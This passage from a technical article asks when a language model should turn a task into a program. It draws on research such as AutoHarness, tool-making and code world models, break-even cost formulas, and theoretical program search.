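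The 46 excludes four requests that ended in server errors. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may go longer without needing code.

A further experiment tested whether having a working program helped models that couldn't execute it. Two smaller Qwen models first solved a step with code. The researchers then left the program in the context, switched off execution and gave the models the next step. Both scored below 1%, no better than guessing, and three rounds of revision didn't help. This agrees with Apple's finding that putting the algorithm in the prompt made little difference.

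### Running programs inside a transformer

If a model can't reliably follow a program by writing out its reasoning, engineers could give the network built-in machinery for running programs. *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and hand-set weights can emulate a simple computer when run in a loop. *ALTA* provides a compiler that turns symbolic programs into transformer weights.

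The company Percepta took this furthest. *Can LLMs Be Computers?* (Tzamos, 2026) describes a transformer that executes C programs for millions of steps without calling an external tool. Its weights contain an interpreter for WebAssembly, a simple instruction set that web browsers also use. The network writes out the program's execution as tokens and retrieves the values it needs from earlier tokens.

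Ordinary attention would make this slow, because it compares each new token with all the earlier ones. Percepta's design limits each attention head, the unit that does the comparing, to two numbers per token. As austegard.com explains in *Yes, LLMs Can Be Computers. Now What?*, memory addresses then become points on a parabola. For instance, if address i has the key (2i, −i²) and a lookup of address q uses the query (q, 1), the match score is

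2iq − i² = q² − (i − q)²,

which is highest exactly when i = q. Finding the best match becomes a geometric search that takes a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the number of tokens. After a million tokens, about 20 comparisons can replace a million.

According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the system solved a very hard Sudoku and ran at over 30,000 tokens a second on an ordinary processor. That speed implies a small network, and Maxim AI's *Computation Beyond Tool Use* also calls it small. If the processor performs 10^12 operations a second, at two operations per parameter, the network can have at most about 17 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a large language model. Maxim AI describes the network as trained, but austegard.com describes an interpreter compiled directly into the weights, and Tzamos also describes building a computer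 inside the transformer. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about what weights can hold than about what ordinary training would find.

It is also much slower than running the program directly. Even if each token completed a whole instruction, a processor core executing ten billion instructions a second would run the program about 300,000 times faster. A language model with such a component could do without the external interpreter, but it would still have to write the program.

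### Reading programs out of trained weights

The opposite route starts with a trained network and tries to recover the program hidden in it, which Byrnes's imaginary compiler would do automatically. This is always possible in a trivial sense, because the list of multiplications a network performs is already a program, but that program is no faster than the network. To save computation, somebody has to recognise a shorter method that gives the same answers.

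Nanda and colleagues managed this for a complete network, but the network had only about 227,000 parameters and did one task. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) did the same kind of analysis for a transformer trained to multiply modulo a prime. Earlier researchers had found a complicated mix of frequencies in such networks and concluded that the method was hard to interpret. The mix was complicated because the weights had been analysed with a transform suited to addition. A transform suited to multiplication revealed a simple method, in which the network turns each number into an exponent and adds the exponents. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁶, which is 1.

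The success depended on people guessing the right mathematics in advance, which makes the process hard to automate. In models with billions of parameters, researchers have so far recovered only fragments, such as the 28 neurons in Llama and the two paths for 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku. People already knew how to program all these tasks, so nobody needed to extract an algorithm from the network to get a faster version.

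## How a model turns a task into a program

To turn a familiar kind of task into a program, a model has to identify which known method fits, implement it correctly, and find the cases where it fails.

### A worked example

Suppose a care home asks a language model to work out the hours on 3,000 timesheet lines. Most look like "Amira 09:00-17:30". After reading a few dozen, the model can infer that nearly every line contains two times, and that subtracting the first from the second gives the hours.

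Next, the model decides what the program takes in and what it returns. Here the input is the text of one line. The output is either a number of hours or a signal that the program cannot treat the line. Without that signal, the function would have to return some number for "Jonas 22:00 till late", and the number would be wrong. The model then writes a first draft:

```
function hours(line):
    if line does not contain two times in the form HH:MM-HH:MM:
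        return "hand back"
    start, end = the two times, in minutes after midnight
    return (end - start) / 60
```

To test the draft, the model picks a few lines, works out the answers itself and compares them with what the program returns.

| Line | Expected | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| Amira 09:00-17:30 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| Jonas 22:00 till late | hand back | hand back |
| Amira 22:00-06:00 | 8 | −16 |

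The third test reveals a bug. A night shift ends on the following day, so the end time is the smaller number and the subtraction goes wrong. The program ran without an error message, and only the comparison with a known answer exposed the mistake. The model adds two lines before the last one:

```
    if end < start:
        end = end + 24 * 60
```

All three tests now pass, but the repair makes one kind of error harder to notice. If somebody enters the times of a day shift in the wrong order, as "17:00-09:00", the first draft would return −8, which is obviously wrong, but the repaired version returns a believable 16. The model can guard against this by also handing back any shift longer than 14 hours and adding the reversed line to the tests.

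The function then needs wrapping with a name, a short description and an example call, so that it can go into a tool library and a model can use it later without reading the code. The harness runs the function over all 3,000 lines, and it returns perhaps 60 that it can't handle. The model reads those or asks the care home about them. If 50 of the 60 follow another pattern, such as "10pm-6am", the model can extend the function and run it again.

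### From single answers to reusable functions

The earliest systems covered only part of this process. In program-aided reasoning, a model writes code for a single question and an interpreter runs it to compute the answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, name two such methods, PAL and Program of Thoughts, which were designed mainly to get the arithmetic in a chain of reasoning right. Running code prevents calculation errors, but the code contains the numbers from one question, so the model has to write new code for the next.

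Cai and colleagues had a strong model write a general function once, and a cheaper model then used it. The tool maker, GPT-4, received three solved examples of a task and wrote a Python function to solve them. If the function crashed, GPT-4 received the error message and tried again, up to three times. It then wrote tests from three further examples, which also showed how to turn a question in ordinary language into a call to the function. The function and these sample calls formed the finished tool, which was included in the prompt of the tool user, GPT-3.5 Turbo. At the time, a call to GPT-4 cost more than 15 times as much as one to GPT-3.5.

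The researchers tried this on six tasks, with 240 test questions each. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Method GPT-4 chose | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering five objects from clues | try every order | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 |
| Tracking swapped objects | simulate the swaps | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| Closing open brackets | a stack | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 |
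| Sorting words | a sort | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 |
| Finding a number from its remainders | search or Euclid's algorithm | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Scheduling a meeting | intersect free times | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 |

With the tool, the cheaper model beat GPT-4 working alone on four tasks and nearly matched it on a fifth. It fell clearly short only on ordering objects from clues. Five objects have only 120 possible orders, and a program can check them all without error. But the model using the tool first has to translate each clue into a condition, and mistakes in that step probably account for most of the wrong answers. GPT-4 scored 86.6% on this task with the tool, slightly worse than without it.

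Translation also caused errors on the bracket task. When GPT-4 used the tool, it sometimes closed a few brackets itself while copying the question into the call, so the function received the wrong input. GPT-4 scored 87.5%, lower than GPT-3.5 with the same tool.

Testing did more to reject bad tools than to improve them. In 60 trials of tool making, error messages at the testing stage led to a successful correction only twice. One reason is that the model could change only its test calls at that stage, not the function. GPT-3.5 made no valid tool in five attempts at each of three tasks, mainly because its functions fitted only the three examples. GPT-4 succeeded in at least three attempts out of five on every task. These models are now several generations old, so their failure rates are weak evidence about current ones, but separate test cases can still catch a function that merely reproduces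 its examples.

Cai and colleagues also tested whether the code itself mattered or whether other help from GPT-4 would work as well. For the ordering task, they gave GPT-3.5 worked reasoning that GPT-4 had written instead of the function. GPT-3.5 scored 36.8%, less than half its score with the function.

To handle a mixed stream of requests, the researchers added a dispatcher, a cheap model that matches each request to an existing tool. If no tool fits, the request goes to a strong model or a person, and the system keeps it as an example. Once the system has enough examples of the same kind, the tool maker writes a new function. GPT-3.5 picked the right tool for about 95% of requests and correctly judged whether a request needed a new tool about 96% of the time. The remaining errors matter because a request sent to the wrong tool may still get a plausible answer.

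### Writing the parts of a search

Many puzzles require a search through possible moves. A model can itself judge every position that comes up, or it can write code that generates and tests positions.

In the number puzzle Game of 24, for example, the player combines four numbers by addition, subtraction, multiplication and division to make 24. A position is the list of numbers still in play. Each move replaces two of them with one result, so four numbers allow at most 36 moves, three allow 18 and two allow 6. A complete search visits at most 36 + 36 × 18 + 36 × 18 × 6 = 4,572 positions. A program can check them all in a fraction of a second, whereas a model that judged each position in a separate call would need thousands of calls for one puzzle.

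*Tree of Thoughts* (2023) is the best-known system of the first type. GPT-4 proposes steps and judges the resulting positions, and the search drops those that look hopeless. This limits the number of calls to GPT-4 but can discard a good position. On small crosswords, GPT-4 sometimes judged a word impossible even though the puzzle was already solved, possibly because it did not recognise rare words.

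In *Thought of Search*, Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2024) had the model write two functions instead. The successor function takes a position and returns every position that one move can reach. The goal test checks whether a position is a solution. A standard search algorithm then runs the search without the model. On four kinds of search problem, this approach solved every instance with only a few model calls, while the comparison methods needed hundreds of thousands of calls and were much less accurate.

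If both functions are correct, a search that tries every position is sound, meaning that any solution it returns is valid, and complete, meaning that it finds a solution if there is one. A model that prunes positions by judgement can guarantee neither. In the original method, a person worked with the model to get the functions right. *Automating Thought of Search* (Cao, Katz and colleagues, 2025) replaced the person with automatic tests, some general and some specific to the problem, and fed the results back to the model. Accuracy stayed at 100% with models of various sizes, and the functions needed few rounds of correction.

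### AutoHarness

A puzzle's rules are usually short enough to state in full. But in *AutoHarness*, published in March 2026, Lou and colleagues at Google DeepMind tackled games where the model had to work out which moves were legal partly from its mistakes. Illegal moves had caused 78% of the losses of the model they used, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a chess competition between language models.

The games came from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. The researchers excluded nine whose moves are free conversation, leaving 145, many of them variants of the same game. They also deleted the lists of available moves that some games print, so that the code couldn't copy them.

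For each game, Gemini wrote two functions. One proposes a move from the text of the board, and the other checks whether a given move is legal. The system then improved them in a loop:

1. It played ten games in parallel, for up to 1,000 steps, and stopped as soon as the code crashed or made an illegal move.
2. It collected up to five failed steps, and a component called the critic combined their error messages.
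3. Gemini received the code with these errors and wrote a new version.

Having two functions helps locate a fault. If the checker accepted a move that the game rejected, both functions were wrong and Gemini revised them. If the checker correctly marked the move as illegal, only the proposing function needed revision.

A new version can be worse than the old one, so the system kept all versions in a tree that links each program to its revisions. It chose the next version to revise by Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each version from the range of quality that its record makes plausible, then picks the version with the highest value. This method usually picks versions with good scores, but it sometimes picks one that the system has rarely tried, because that version's range is wide. The search can therefore leave a version that has stopped improving and return to an earlier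 one.

In the 32 games later used to compare players, the search took 14.5 rounds on average. Nineteen games took fewer than ten rounds, while chess took 64. The number of rounds seems to have depended partly on luck, since the large-board version of the board game Breakthrough took 9 rounds and the small-board version took 136. In new test matches, the finished code made only legal moves in all 145 games.

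Lou and colleagues mostly used the code as an action verifier, which checks the moves the model proposes. Across 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with this verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. In 16 one-player games, the verifier raised Flash's average score from 0.673 to 0.745, while Pro averaged 0.707.

Even with the harness, Gemini made some illegal moves in 7 of the 16 one-player games. The highest rate was 3.4% of moves, in a sliding-tile puzzle. This is possibly because the earlier test used moves from the proposing function, while the model came up with other kinds of moves that the checker wrongly accepted. Such a harness is also less useful for a stronger model. GPT-5.2-High, an OpenAI model set to reason at length, made no illegal moves in 14 of the 16 games without any help.

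The same two functions can also serve as an action filter or as a code policy. With the action filter, the model ranks the legal moves. For the code policy, the researchers changed the measure that guides the search, because a legal move can still be a bad one. A program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5r otherwise, where r is the game's score between 0 and 1. Learning to play well took 89.4 rounds on average, longer than learning the rules.

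In the 16 one-player games, the code policies scored an average of 0.870, compared with 0.844 for GPT-5.2-High. Running the policies cost almost nothing, while testing GPT-5.2 with and without long reasoning cost about $640. That excludes the cost of writing the policies, which took a cheaper model about 1,430 rounds of revision across the 16 games. Whether writing them saves money depends on how often they are used.

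The results varied widely between games. Against GPT-5.2-High, the code policies won three games, lost five and tied eight. Their higher average comes from the number puzzle 2048, the sliding-tile puzzle and a peg-jumping puzzle, in which they scored 1.0 and GPT-5.2-High scored 0.429. All three games reward careful bookkeeping over many moves. The code policies' worst result was in Bandit, a game about choosing between options with unknown payouts, where they scored 0.459 and GPT-5.2-High scored 1.0. GPT-5.2-High also played each game only five times, to limit costs. The gap of 0.026 between the averages is therefore weak evidence that either is the better player, though the difference in running cost is much clearer.

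The Minesweeper program shows what such a policy can contain. If the number of mines left to find around a clue equals the number of unknown neighbours, the program marks all those neighbours as mines. If no mines are left, it marks them as safe. It also compares pairs of clues whose neighbours overlap, and when nothing is certain it opens the square with the lowest estimated risk. Part of that estimate assumes the board has ten mines, which suits a standard small board, but the program would keep using that number without warning on a board with more.

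### Why a second player makes it harder

Lou and colleagues did not write code policies for two-player games. In a one-player puzzle, a fixed set of rules can often find a good move from the board alone. In a two-player game, the value of a move depends on how the opponent can reply, so a strong program usually has to look ahead while it plays. This requires code that can predict the position after any move, which is much more than checking whether a move is legal.

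In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a code world model, which is a playable copy of a game. Its functions list the legal moves, compute the next position, detect the end of the game and give the score. Before each move, a standard planning algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, used the copy to run 1,000 simulations of play from the current position. It ran more simulations of moves that had gone well so far. No language model runs during play, so the copy and the planner together also form a code policy, although one that does far more computation per move than a list of rules.

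The model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, received the rules in plain language and five recorded games between random players. Each recorded move became a test of whether the code, given the position and the move, produced the position that followed. When a test failed, Gemini received the stack trace, which is the interpreter's report of where the program failed, and revised the code. As in *AutoHarness*, Thompson sampling determined which version to revise.

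Games with hidden information require another function. In poker, a planner can't simulate the rest of the game without assuming something about the other player's cards. Gemini therefore wrote a function that guesses a full history of the game, including the deal, from what one player has seen. The researchers tested a guess by running it through the world model and checking that it reproduced the player's observations. A guess that passes is possible but may be unlikely, so the test doesn't ensure that the function produces each history with the right probability.

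The resulting players matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of ten games when it played directly. The researchers had invented four of the ten, so Gemini cannot have learned those from the web. In the five games without hidden information, the code was almost always right, and the players did about as well as a planner with the true rules. Gin rummy was the hardest to program. After 500 model calls, the code still failed roughly a fifth of its tests, probably because scoring a hand takes several dependent steps. The gin rummy player still matched or beat Gemini, but only because Gemini played the game so badly.

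Carter Wendelken, a co-author of both papers, compared the approaches in a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Code World Models and AutoHarness for LLM Agents* (2026). Wendelken described a move checker as a partial world model that predicts whether a move is valid but not what follows from it. A move checker is easier to learn than a full world model, but it leaves strategy to the language model, which has to run at every move. A full world model is harder to learn but has more uses once learned. In Wendelken's view, code policies work well in simple settings and less well in games with more players who are hard to predict. Larger models wrote noticeably better world models, whereas the move checkers worked well with both a small and a large Gemini model.

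### Rules that the tests never reach

All these methods accept a program once it passes tests drawn from a sample. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, studied what happens when the sample misses a rule. The study used a small board game with an added tiebreak, which decides the winner by the pieces left when the game reaches its maximum length. The tiebreak decided only 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of games between competent ones.

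A world model without the tiebreak could pass every test on random games. It was also right at least 98% of the time on the positions its planner examined during play. Yet over 4,800 games, the planner using it scored 40.4% against a planner with the true rules, while an equal player scored 49.5%.

Aguilar Martín gives a formula for the expected harm:

danger = play cost × (1 − r)^N

The play cost is the score lost because the rule is missing, 0.091 in this game. The chance that a random game triggers the rule is r, and N is the number of test games. The second factor is the probability that none of them triggers the rule. With r = 0.025, that probability is 88% for five test games and 8% for a hundred. The same calculation applies to the care home's timesheets. If one line in forty is a night shift, a random sample of ten lines will include no night shifts 78% of the time, and the first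 draft of the program would pass.

More examples did not repair the fault. The GPT-5 models that wrote the code reliably programmed the rules in their instructions, but they failed to infer the missing rule even from examples chosen to show it. Adding the rule to the description works better. For the timesheets, somebody who knows the care home could mention that it has night shifts. Another remedy is to test the program on skilled play. In a second game, built to expose the problem, a faulty program for guessing hidden information passed 2,000 random test games but lost every real game. When Aguilar Martín replaced one of the 2,000 with a game by a competent planner, the test caught the fault. This needs a trustworthy player and access to the real game, and many practical tasks offer neither.

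### Adapting software that already exists

For some tasks, it is better to use a program that specialists have spent years developing. *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf, Zhou and Tripakis, 2026) compares language models with such programs at writing code from a formal specification. In one test, each specification was a set of logical conditions on a controller's behaviour over time, such as that every request eventually gets a response. The specialist tool ltlsynt produced controllers for 396 of 433 specifications in an average of 4.6 seconds each, and a checker confirmed 354 of them within its time limit. GPT-5 produced 229 confirmed controllers, taking 107 seconds each.

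GPT-5 had only one attempt at each specification and saw no error messages. In 51 cases the checker could not parse its file, and a second attempt might have fixed many of those. The comparison therefore understates what a model could do with the repair loop described above. But a model that recognises this kind of task can simply call ltlsynt, which runs on an ordinary processor.

Factoring large numbers makes the choice even clearer. The RSA encryption system relies on the difficulty of factoring a product of two large primes, and since 1991 researchers have measured their progress on a published list of such products. A model can easily write a correct ten-line program that tries every possible divisor. But for RSA-896, a number on the list with 896 binary digits, that program might need about 10^135 divisions, so it would never finish.

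Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored RSA-896 on September 19, 2026 with Claude's help, as PostQuantum.com reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Claude adapted existing open-source software to run on GPUs rather than writing a factoring program from scratch. The work ran on otherwise idle machines.

The record that Weis broke was set in the same way. Eric Lu of Cognition had factored RSA-260, which has 862 binary digits, on September 3, using the company's coding agent Devin. The work started from CADO-NFS, free software from the French research institute INRIA. According to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020), researchers had used the same software to set the previous record by factoring RSA-250, which has 829 binary digits. That took 2,700 years of processor-core time, spread over tens of thousands of machines.

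Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026) reports that Lu used a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, to factor RSA-260. The algorithm first collects billions of numerical relations, a stage called sieving, then solves a huge system of equations to combine them into the factors. The Devin agents helped write and speed up GPU code for both stages, tune the settings and organise the runs. The computation took about 4,900 GPU-days, 3,813 of them for sieving, and was worth roughly $414,000. Lu estimates that the new code made sieving about ten times cheaper than the best publicly known method.

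A tenfold saving is large for software that experts had already optimised, though replacing a model's written arithmetic with a program saves far more, by factors of millions. Starting from existing software also makes testing easier, because an agent can run the old and new versions on small numbers and compare the results. Anyone can check the final answer by multiplying the two factors.

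## When writing a program pays for itself

Suppose a model can do one case of a task directly at cost c. Writing, checking and maintaining a program for the task costs F, and running the program costs p per case. The program hands back a share r of the cases, which the model then does at the usual cost c. All the costs have to be in the same unit, such as tokens, joules or dollars. For n cases, the totals are

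without the program: nc

with the program: F + np + nrc

The two are equal at the break-even point:

n = F / ((1 − r)c − p)

The denominator is the average saving per case. If it is zero or negative, the program never repays F, however often it runs.

For the care home with 3,000 timesheet lines, suppose the model needs 100 tokens to read a line and write down the hours, and 30,000 tokens to write and test the function. Running the function uses no tokens, so p = 0, and it leaves 60 lines for the model to read, so r = 0.02. The break-even point is then 30,000 / 98, or about 306 lines. For the whole file, the model would use 300,000 tokens working directly and 36,000 with the function.

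In this example p is zero because the harness passes the lines straight to the function. If the model had to write a 40-token call for each line, p would be 40. The table shows how many lines are needed to break even in each case.

| Share handed back | Harness passes the lines | Model writes a call per line |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 306 | 517 |
| 30% | 429 | 1,000 |
| 60% | 750 | never |
| 90% | 3,000 | never |

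### Measured and estimated cases

Some measured break-even points are very low. *Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark of 400 requests in ordinary language, each of which requires calling the right function with the right inputs. Claude Opus 4.5 used 552 tokens to answer a request directly. Writing a program took 9,600 tokens, but the program then ran without the model, so the break-even point was about 17 uses. Sixteen of the 400 programs ran without an error but gave wrong results, which a comparison with known answers caught before the programs were used. Counting those failures raises the average to 10,000 tokens per working program and the break-even point to 18 uses. The 9,600 tokens don't include the work of specifying the tasks or supplying the known answers.

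Savings in tokens can overstate savings in money. At a million requests a month, a single program would cut token use by a factor of more than 50,000. But Trooskens and colleagues estimate that the monthly bill would fall only fortyfold, from $22,000 to $555, because servers account for $500 of each bill.

A program for a harder task can also be cheap to write. *Memory-Guided Tree Search with Cross-Branch Knowledge Transfer for LLM Solver Synthesis* (2026) had models write solvers for combinatorial optimisation, which means finding the best of a huge number of possible arrangements. Depending on the method, a solver cost 6 to 53 cents on average and took 20 to 40 minutes to produce. It then ran on every test problem without the model. This initial cost stays the same however many cases the program handles. In *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), a model writes rules for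 assessing founders, and each round of rule writing takes one model call whether the rules then apply to 1,000 founders or 100,000.

A tool can repay its cost on the first use. Chundru (2026), in *Agentic Compilation*, considers a five-step web task repeated for 500 profiles. An agent that consults the model at every step would read a 20,000-token page 2,500 times, at an estimated cost of $150, or 30 cents per profile. Alternatively, the model can read one cleaned-up page and write a fixed plan of browser actions for ordinary software to carry out. Writing the plan cost between 0.2 and 9.2 cents, depending on the model, so even the most expensive plan cost less than handling one profile step by step.

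That comparison assumes a wasteful agent. Chundru estimates that an agent with heavy caching would cost $15 for the 500 profiles, or 3 cents each, so the most expensive plan would break even after about three profiles. A person also reviews every plan before it runs. If the review takes two minutes at $30 an hour, it adds $1 to F and raises the break-even point to about 36 profiles.

The cost of human review matters more as models get cheaper. If the price of tokens halves, the cost of writing a tool and the cost of working without it both halve, so the break-even point stays the same. The cost of human review doesn't fall, so tools that need it must be used more times to break even. The break-even point also rises if an expensive model writes the tool and a cheap one would otherwise do the work. With a fifteenfold difference in price per token, it rises from 17 uses to about 260.

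### How a tool becomes a loss

The formula includes upkeep in a single sum, but upkeep recurs for as long as the tool is in use. Chundru's design calls the model again only when something breaks the plan, such as a change to the web page. The tokens spent on repairs therefore depend on how often the site changes, and Chundru acknowledges that only long-term studies could show how rare repairs are. If the timesheet function needs 10,000 tokens of repairs a month and saves 98 tokens per line, it must process at least 103 lines a month to save more tokens than its repairs use.

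Without repairs, a program may hand back a growing share of cases. Suppose a smaller care home has 50 lines a month, and its staff gradually switch to an app that writes times in another format. The function hands back 2% of lines in the first month, and the share doubles each month until the function hands back every line in the seventh. By then it has saved 23,700 tokens, fewer than the 30,000 it took to write, and it will save no more. If the share had stayed at 2%, the function would have broken even after 306 lines, early in the seventh month.

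Wrong answers can do more damage than either. Let each undetected error cost L, and let the error rates be e for the model and e′ for the program on the cases it keeps. The average saving per case becomes

(1 − r)(c − (e′ − e)L) − p

At $10 per million tokens, processing a timesheet line with the model costs a tenth of a cent. If the care home has to spend $5 to correct a wrong payslip, the program loses money once its error rate exceeds the model's by more than one line in 5,000. A few reversed shifts could therefore cancel the saving in tokens. The program saves more money if it is more accurate than the model. If the model gets one line in 500 wrong and the program gets none wrong, each line the program handles saves a cent in corrections, ten times the saving in tokens, and the break-even point falls from 306 lines to 28.

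The difference in accuracy can be large. Trooskens and colleagues tested text-matching rules on 5,680 invoices from hundreds of vendors, many with badly scanned text. The rules took 0.6 milliseconds per invoice but correctly extracted only 20.3% of key fields, such as the date and the total, compared with 80.0% for the model. By the formula above, using the rules alone would lose money if a wrong field cost more than about 1.7 times the price of extracting it with the model. If the rules could detect their own failures, they could pass roughly 80% of the fields back to the model, which would raise the break-even point fivefold.

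A mixed design, in which code fixed the order of the steps and called the model only to extract fields, did better. It matched the 80.0% that the model scored alone on key fields and got 80.4% of line items right, compared with the model's 74.5%. The median time per invoice fell from 6.3 seconds to 2.7, although the mean was 10.3 seconds because about a tenth of the invoices needed retries. The model still runs for every invoice, which limits the saving.

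### When nobody knows how often the task will recur

If 3,000 lines are already in a folder, the model can compare that number with the break-even point and write the function immediately. But often a user brings one case and may or may not bring more. Computer scientists study this choice as the ski-rental problem, in which a skier can rent skis for $1 a day or buy them for $10 without knowing how many days the season will last.

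The system can limit its loss by working directly until that work has taken as much effort as writing the tool would, and then writing the tool. If we assume for simplicity that the tool takes no effort to run and leaves no work for the system, there are two possible outcomes.

- The task stops recurring before direct work has cost F. The tool would not have paid off, so working directly was the best choice, and the rule leads to exactly that.
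- The task continues past that point. The rule leads to spending F on direct work and another F on the tool, 2F in total. With hindsight, the best choice was to write the tool at the start for F.

The rule therefore never uses more than twice the resources of the best choice in hindsight. The resources needed to run the program don't weaken this guarantee, because they add to the total for the best choice too. Under this rule, the system would write the timesheet function after 300 lines.

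No other fixed switching point has a better guarantee. Suppose the model writes the tool after using D on direct work, and the task then never comes up again. The total is D + F, while the best choice would have used only the smaller of D and F. Unless D equals F, the total is more than twice that smaller amount. Picking the switching point at random, with suitable probabilities, lowers the expected total to at most about 1.58 times the best possible, whatever the number of cases.

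The rule assumes the system knows nothing about how often a task will recur, but it usually has some evidence. A system asked for "this month's timesheets" can probably expect the same request next month. If the model has already done some cases directly, it can also use them as tests, which makes the program easier to check.

Many compilers use a version of this rule. Java's HotSpot system first runs a program through an interpreter, which starts immediately but runs slowly. HotSpot counts how often each function and loop runs, and translates only those that pass a threshold into machine instructions. By default, the threshold in older server versions was 10,000 calls. Code that has run that often will probably run many more times. The translated code may rely on assumptions, such as that a certain call always leads to the same function. If an assumption fails, HotSpot goes back to the interpreter,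 much as a tool returns a difficult case to the model. The dispatcher built by Cai and colleagues likewise held back a new tool until several similar requests had arrived.

### Dividing effort among many programs

A system with several tools also has to decide which ones deserve more work. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general answer in a 2007 talk on self-improving software (Omohundro 2007, *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*). He begins with the trade-off between a program's size and its speed. A programmer can often make a program faster by making it longer, for example by writing separate code for common cases or storing common answers, though each addition usually speeds it up less than the last. At the extreme, the program becomes a table that lists the answer to every input.

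Now let two programs share a fixed amount of space S. If the first gets s, their total running time is T₁(s) + T₂(S − s). At the minimum, the derivative with respect to s is zero, so

T₁′(s) = T₂′(S − s)

In other words, a little more space would speed up both programs equally. If one would gain more, giving it some of the other's space would reduce the total time. Omohundro applies the same argument to memory, compilation time, learning time and the accuracy of calculations, and calls the result the resource balance principle. In a paper from the same year, *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence*, he argues that self-improvement leads systems to divide all their physical and computational resources this way.

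Suppose a model has a fixed number of tokens to spend on making two tools faster. One tool runs 100 times as often as the other, and each tool's running time per use is inversely proportional to the tokens spent on it. If the model spends x tokens on the busier tool and y on the other, the total running time is proportional to 100/x + 1/y. This is lowest when x = 10y, so the model should spend ten times as many tokens on the busier tool.

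The balance principle assumes that resources can be added in small amounts and that each addition helps a little. This usually isn't true of writing a new tool, because a half-written program usually saves nothing. The break-even formula is therefore a better guide to whether to write the tool, and the balance principle is a better guide to how much further work to put into it.

Deciding how to divide effort also takes effort, which seems to lead to an endless series of decisions about decisions. Omohundro argues that an ideal rational system ends the series once acting has a higher expected value than more thinking. This doesn't show that a trained language model will do the same.

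### Making a special program from a general one

Partial evaluation turns a general program into a special one by fixing some of its inputs. A partial evaluator carries out in advance every step that depends only on the fixed inputs, leaving a shorter program for the other inputs. For example, a routine might raise x to the power n with a loop that runs n times. If n is always 3, the partial evaluator can replace the loop and its counter with x × x × x.

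An interpreter is also a general program. Its inputs are source code and the data that code works on. In 1971, the Japanese computer scientist Yoshihiko Futamura pointed out that partially evaluating the interpreter while holding the source code fixed produces a compiled version of that code.

A language model has a similar role when it applies the same instructions to 3,000 timesheet lines, but partially evaluating its network would save little computation. The harness can store the results of processing the instructions so that the model doesn't have to read them again for every line. The computation for each new token also depends on the line, so it can't be done in advance. The model can instead write a specialised program. A partial evaluator preserves the original program's behaviour by design, but a newly written program may behave differently, so the work of producing it has to include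 testing.

### Searching for the fastest program

In principle, a general solver could search for fast special programs without any insight into the task. Levin search does this for problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring. It runs all possible programs in parallel and checks their outputs, giving each program of l bits a share 2^(−l) of the computer's time. If one of these programs would solve the problem alone in time T, including checking, the search takes at most 2^l × T. For a program of only 100 bits, that limit is about 10^30 × T.

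Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, found a way to remove this multiplying factor. Hutter's algorithm starts from a correct but possibly slow program, or just an exact specification, and searches for faster programs that provably give the same answers. It divides the computer's time among three jobs:

- 10% goes to listing all possible proofs. When a proof shows that some program always gives the same answers as the original and finishes within a stated time limit, the program joins a list.
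- 10% goes to calculating those time limits for the current input.
- 80% goes to running the program with the lowest limit found so far, first for one step, then from the start for two steps, then four, and so on. The restarts allow a switch whenever a faster program joins the list.

Let t be the proven time limit of any program that could join the list, and τ the time needed to calculate that limit. Hutter proves that the total time is at most

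5t + dτ + c

where d and c are constants that don't depend on the input. The 5 comes from the restarts and the 80% share. The last run is long enough once its length exceeds t, and because lengths double, it is at most 2t. All the runs together take less than twice the last one, so at most 4t steps. At 80% of the computer's speed, 4t steps take 5t.

For example, the standard way to multiply two n-by-n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, and a well-known faster method takes a number proportional to n^2.81. Given only the standard method, the algorithm would find the faster one or an even faster one. For large enough matrices, it would take at most about five times as long as the best method it could find.

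The constant c makes the algorithm useless in practice because it includes the time to go through every possible proof up to the one needed. The number of candidates doubles with each extra bit, so a proof of 1,000 bits, or about 125 characters of text, comes after about 10^301 others. Real proofs that a program is correct are usually far longer. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous". The result also requires an exact definition of the problem, so it doesn't help with judging whether an apology sounds sincere.

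A trained model shortens the search because it tries likely programs first. A ten-line program might have 300 characters, or 2,400 bits, so listing every program of that length would mean going through about 10^722 programs. A model with a 10% chance of writing a correct program on each attempt needs ten attempts on average, however many programs of that length exist. The code policies in *AutoHarness*, for example, took Lou and colleagues only about 89 rounds of revision each.

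Hutter's algorithm runs only programs that have been proved correct, while a model's program has usually passed only a sample of tests and so lacks that guarantee. In principle, a model can guess the proof as well. By Hutter's analysis, the time to check a proof grows only with the square of its length. The algorithm's astronomical running time comes entirely from the number of candidate proofs, and a good guess reduces how many must be checked.

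A problem may have no fastest program. The computer scientist Manuel Blum proved that for some problems, every program that solves them has a much faster alternative, which has a faster alternative in turn, without end. The programs in such a series keep getting longer, and no algorithm can generate the series. Hutter avoids this difficulty by considering only programs whose correctness and time limits can be proved. Blum's problems are artificial, and his theorem doesn't imply that sorting or adding invoices has this property. Whether a fastest version exists matters little for practical tools, because the search should stop once finding the next improvement would take more work than it would save.

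### Speeding up programs that already exist

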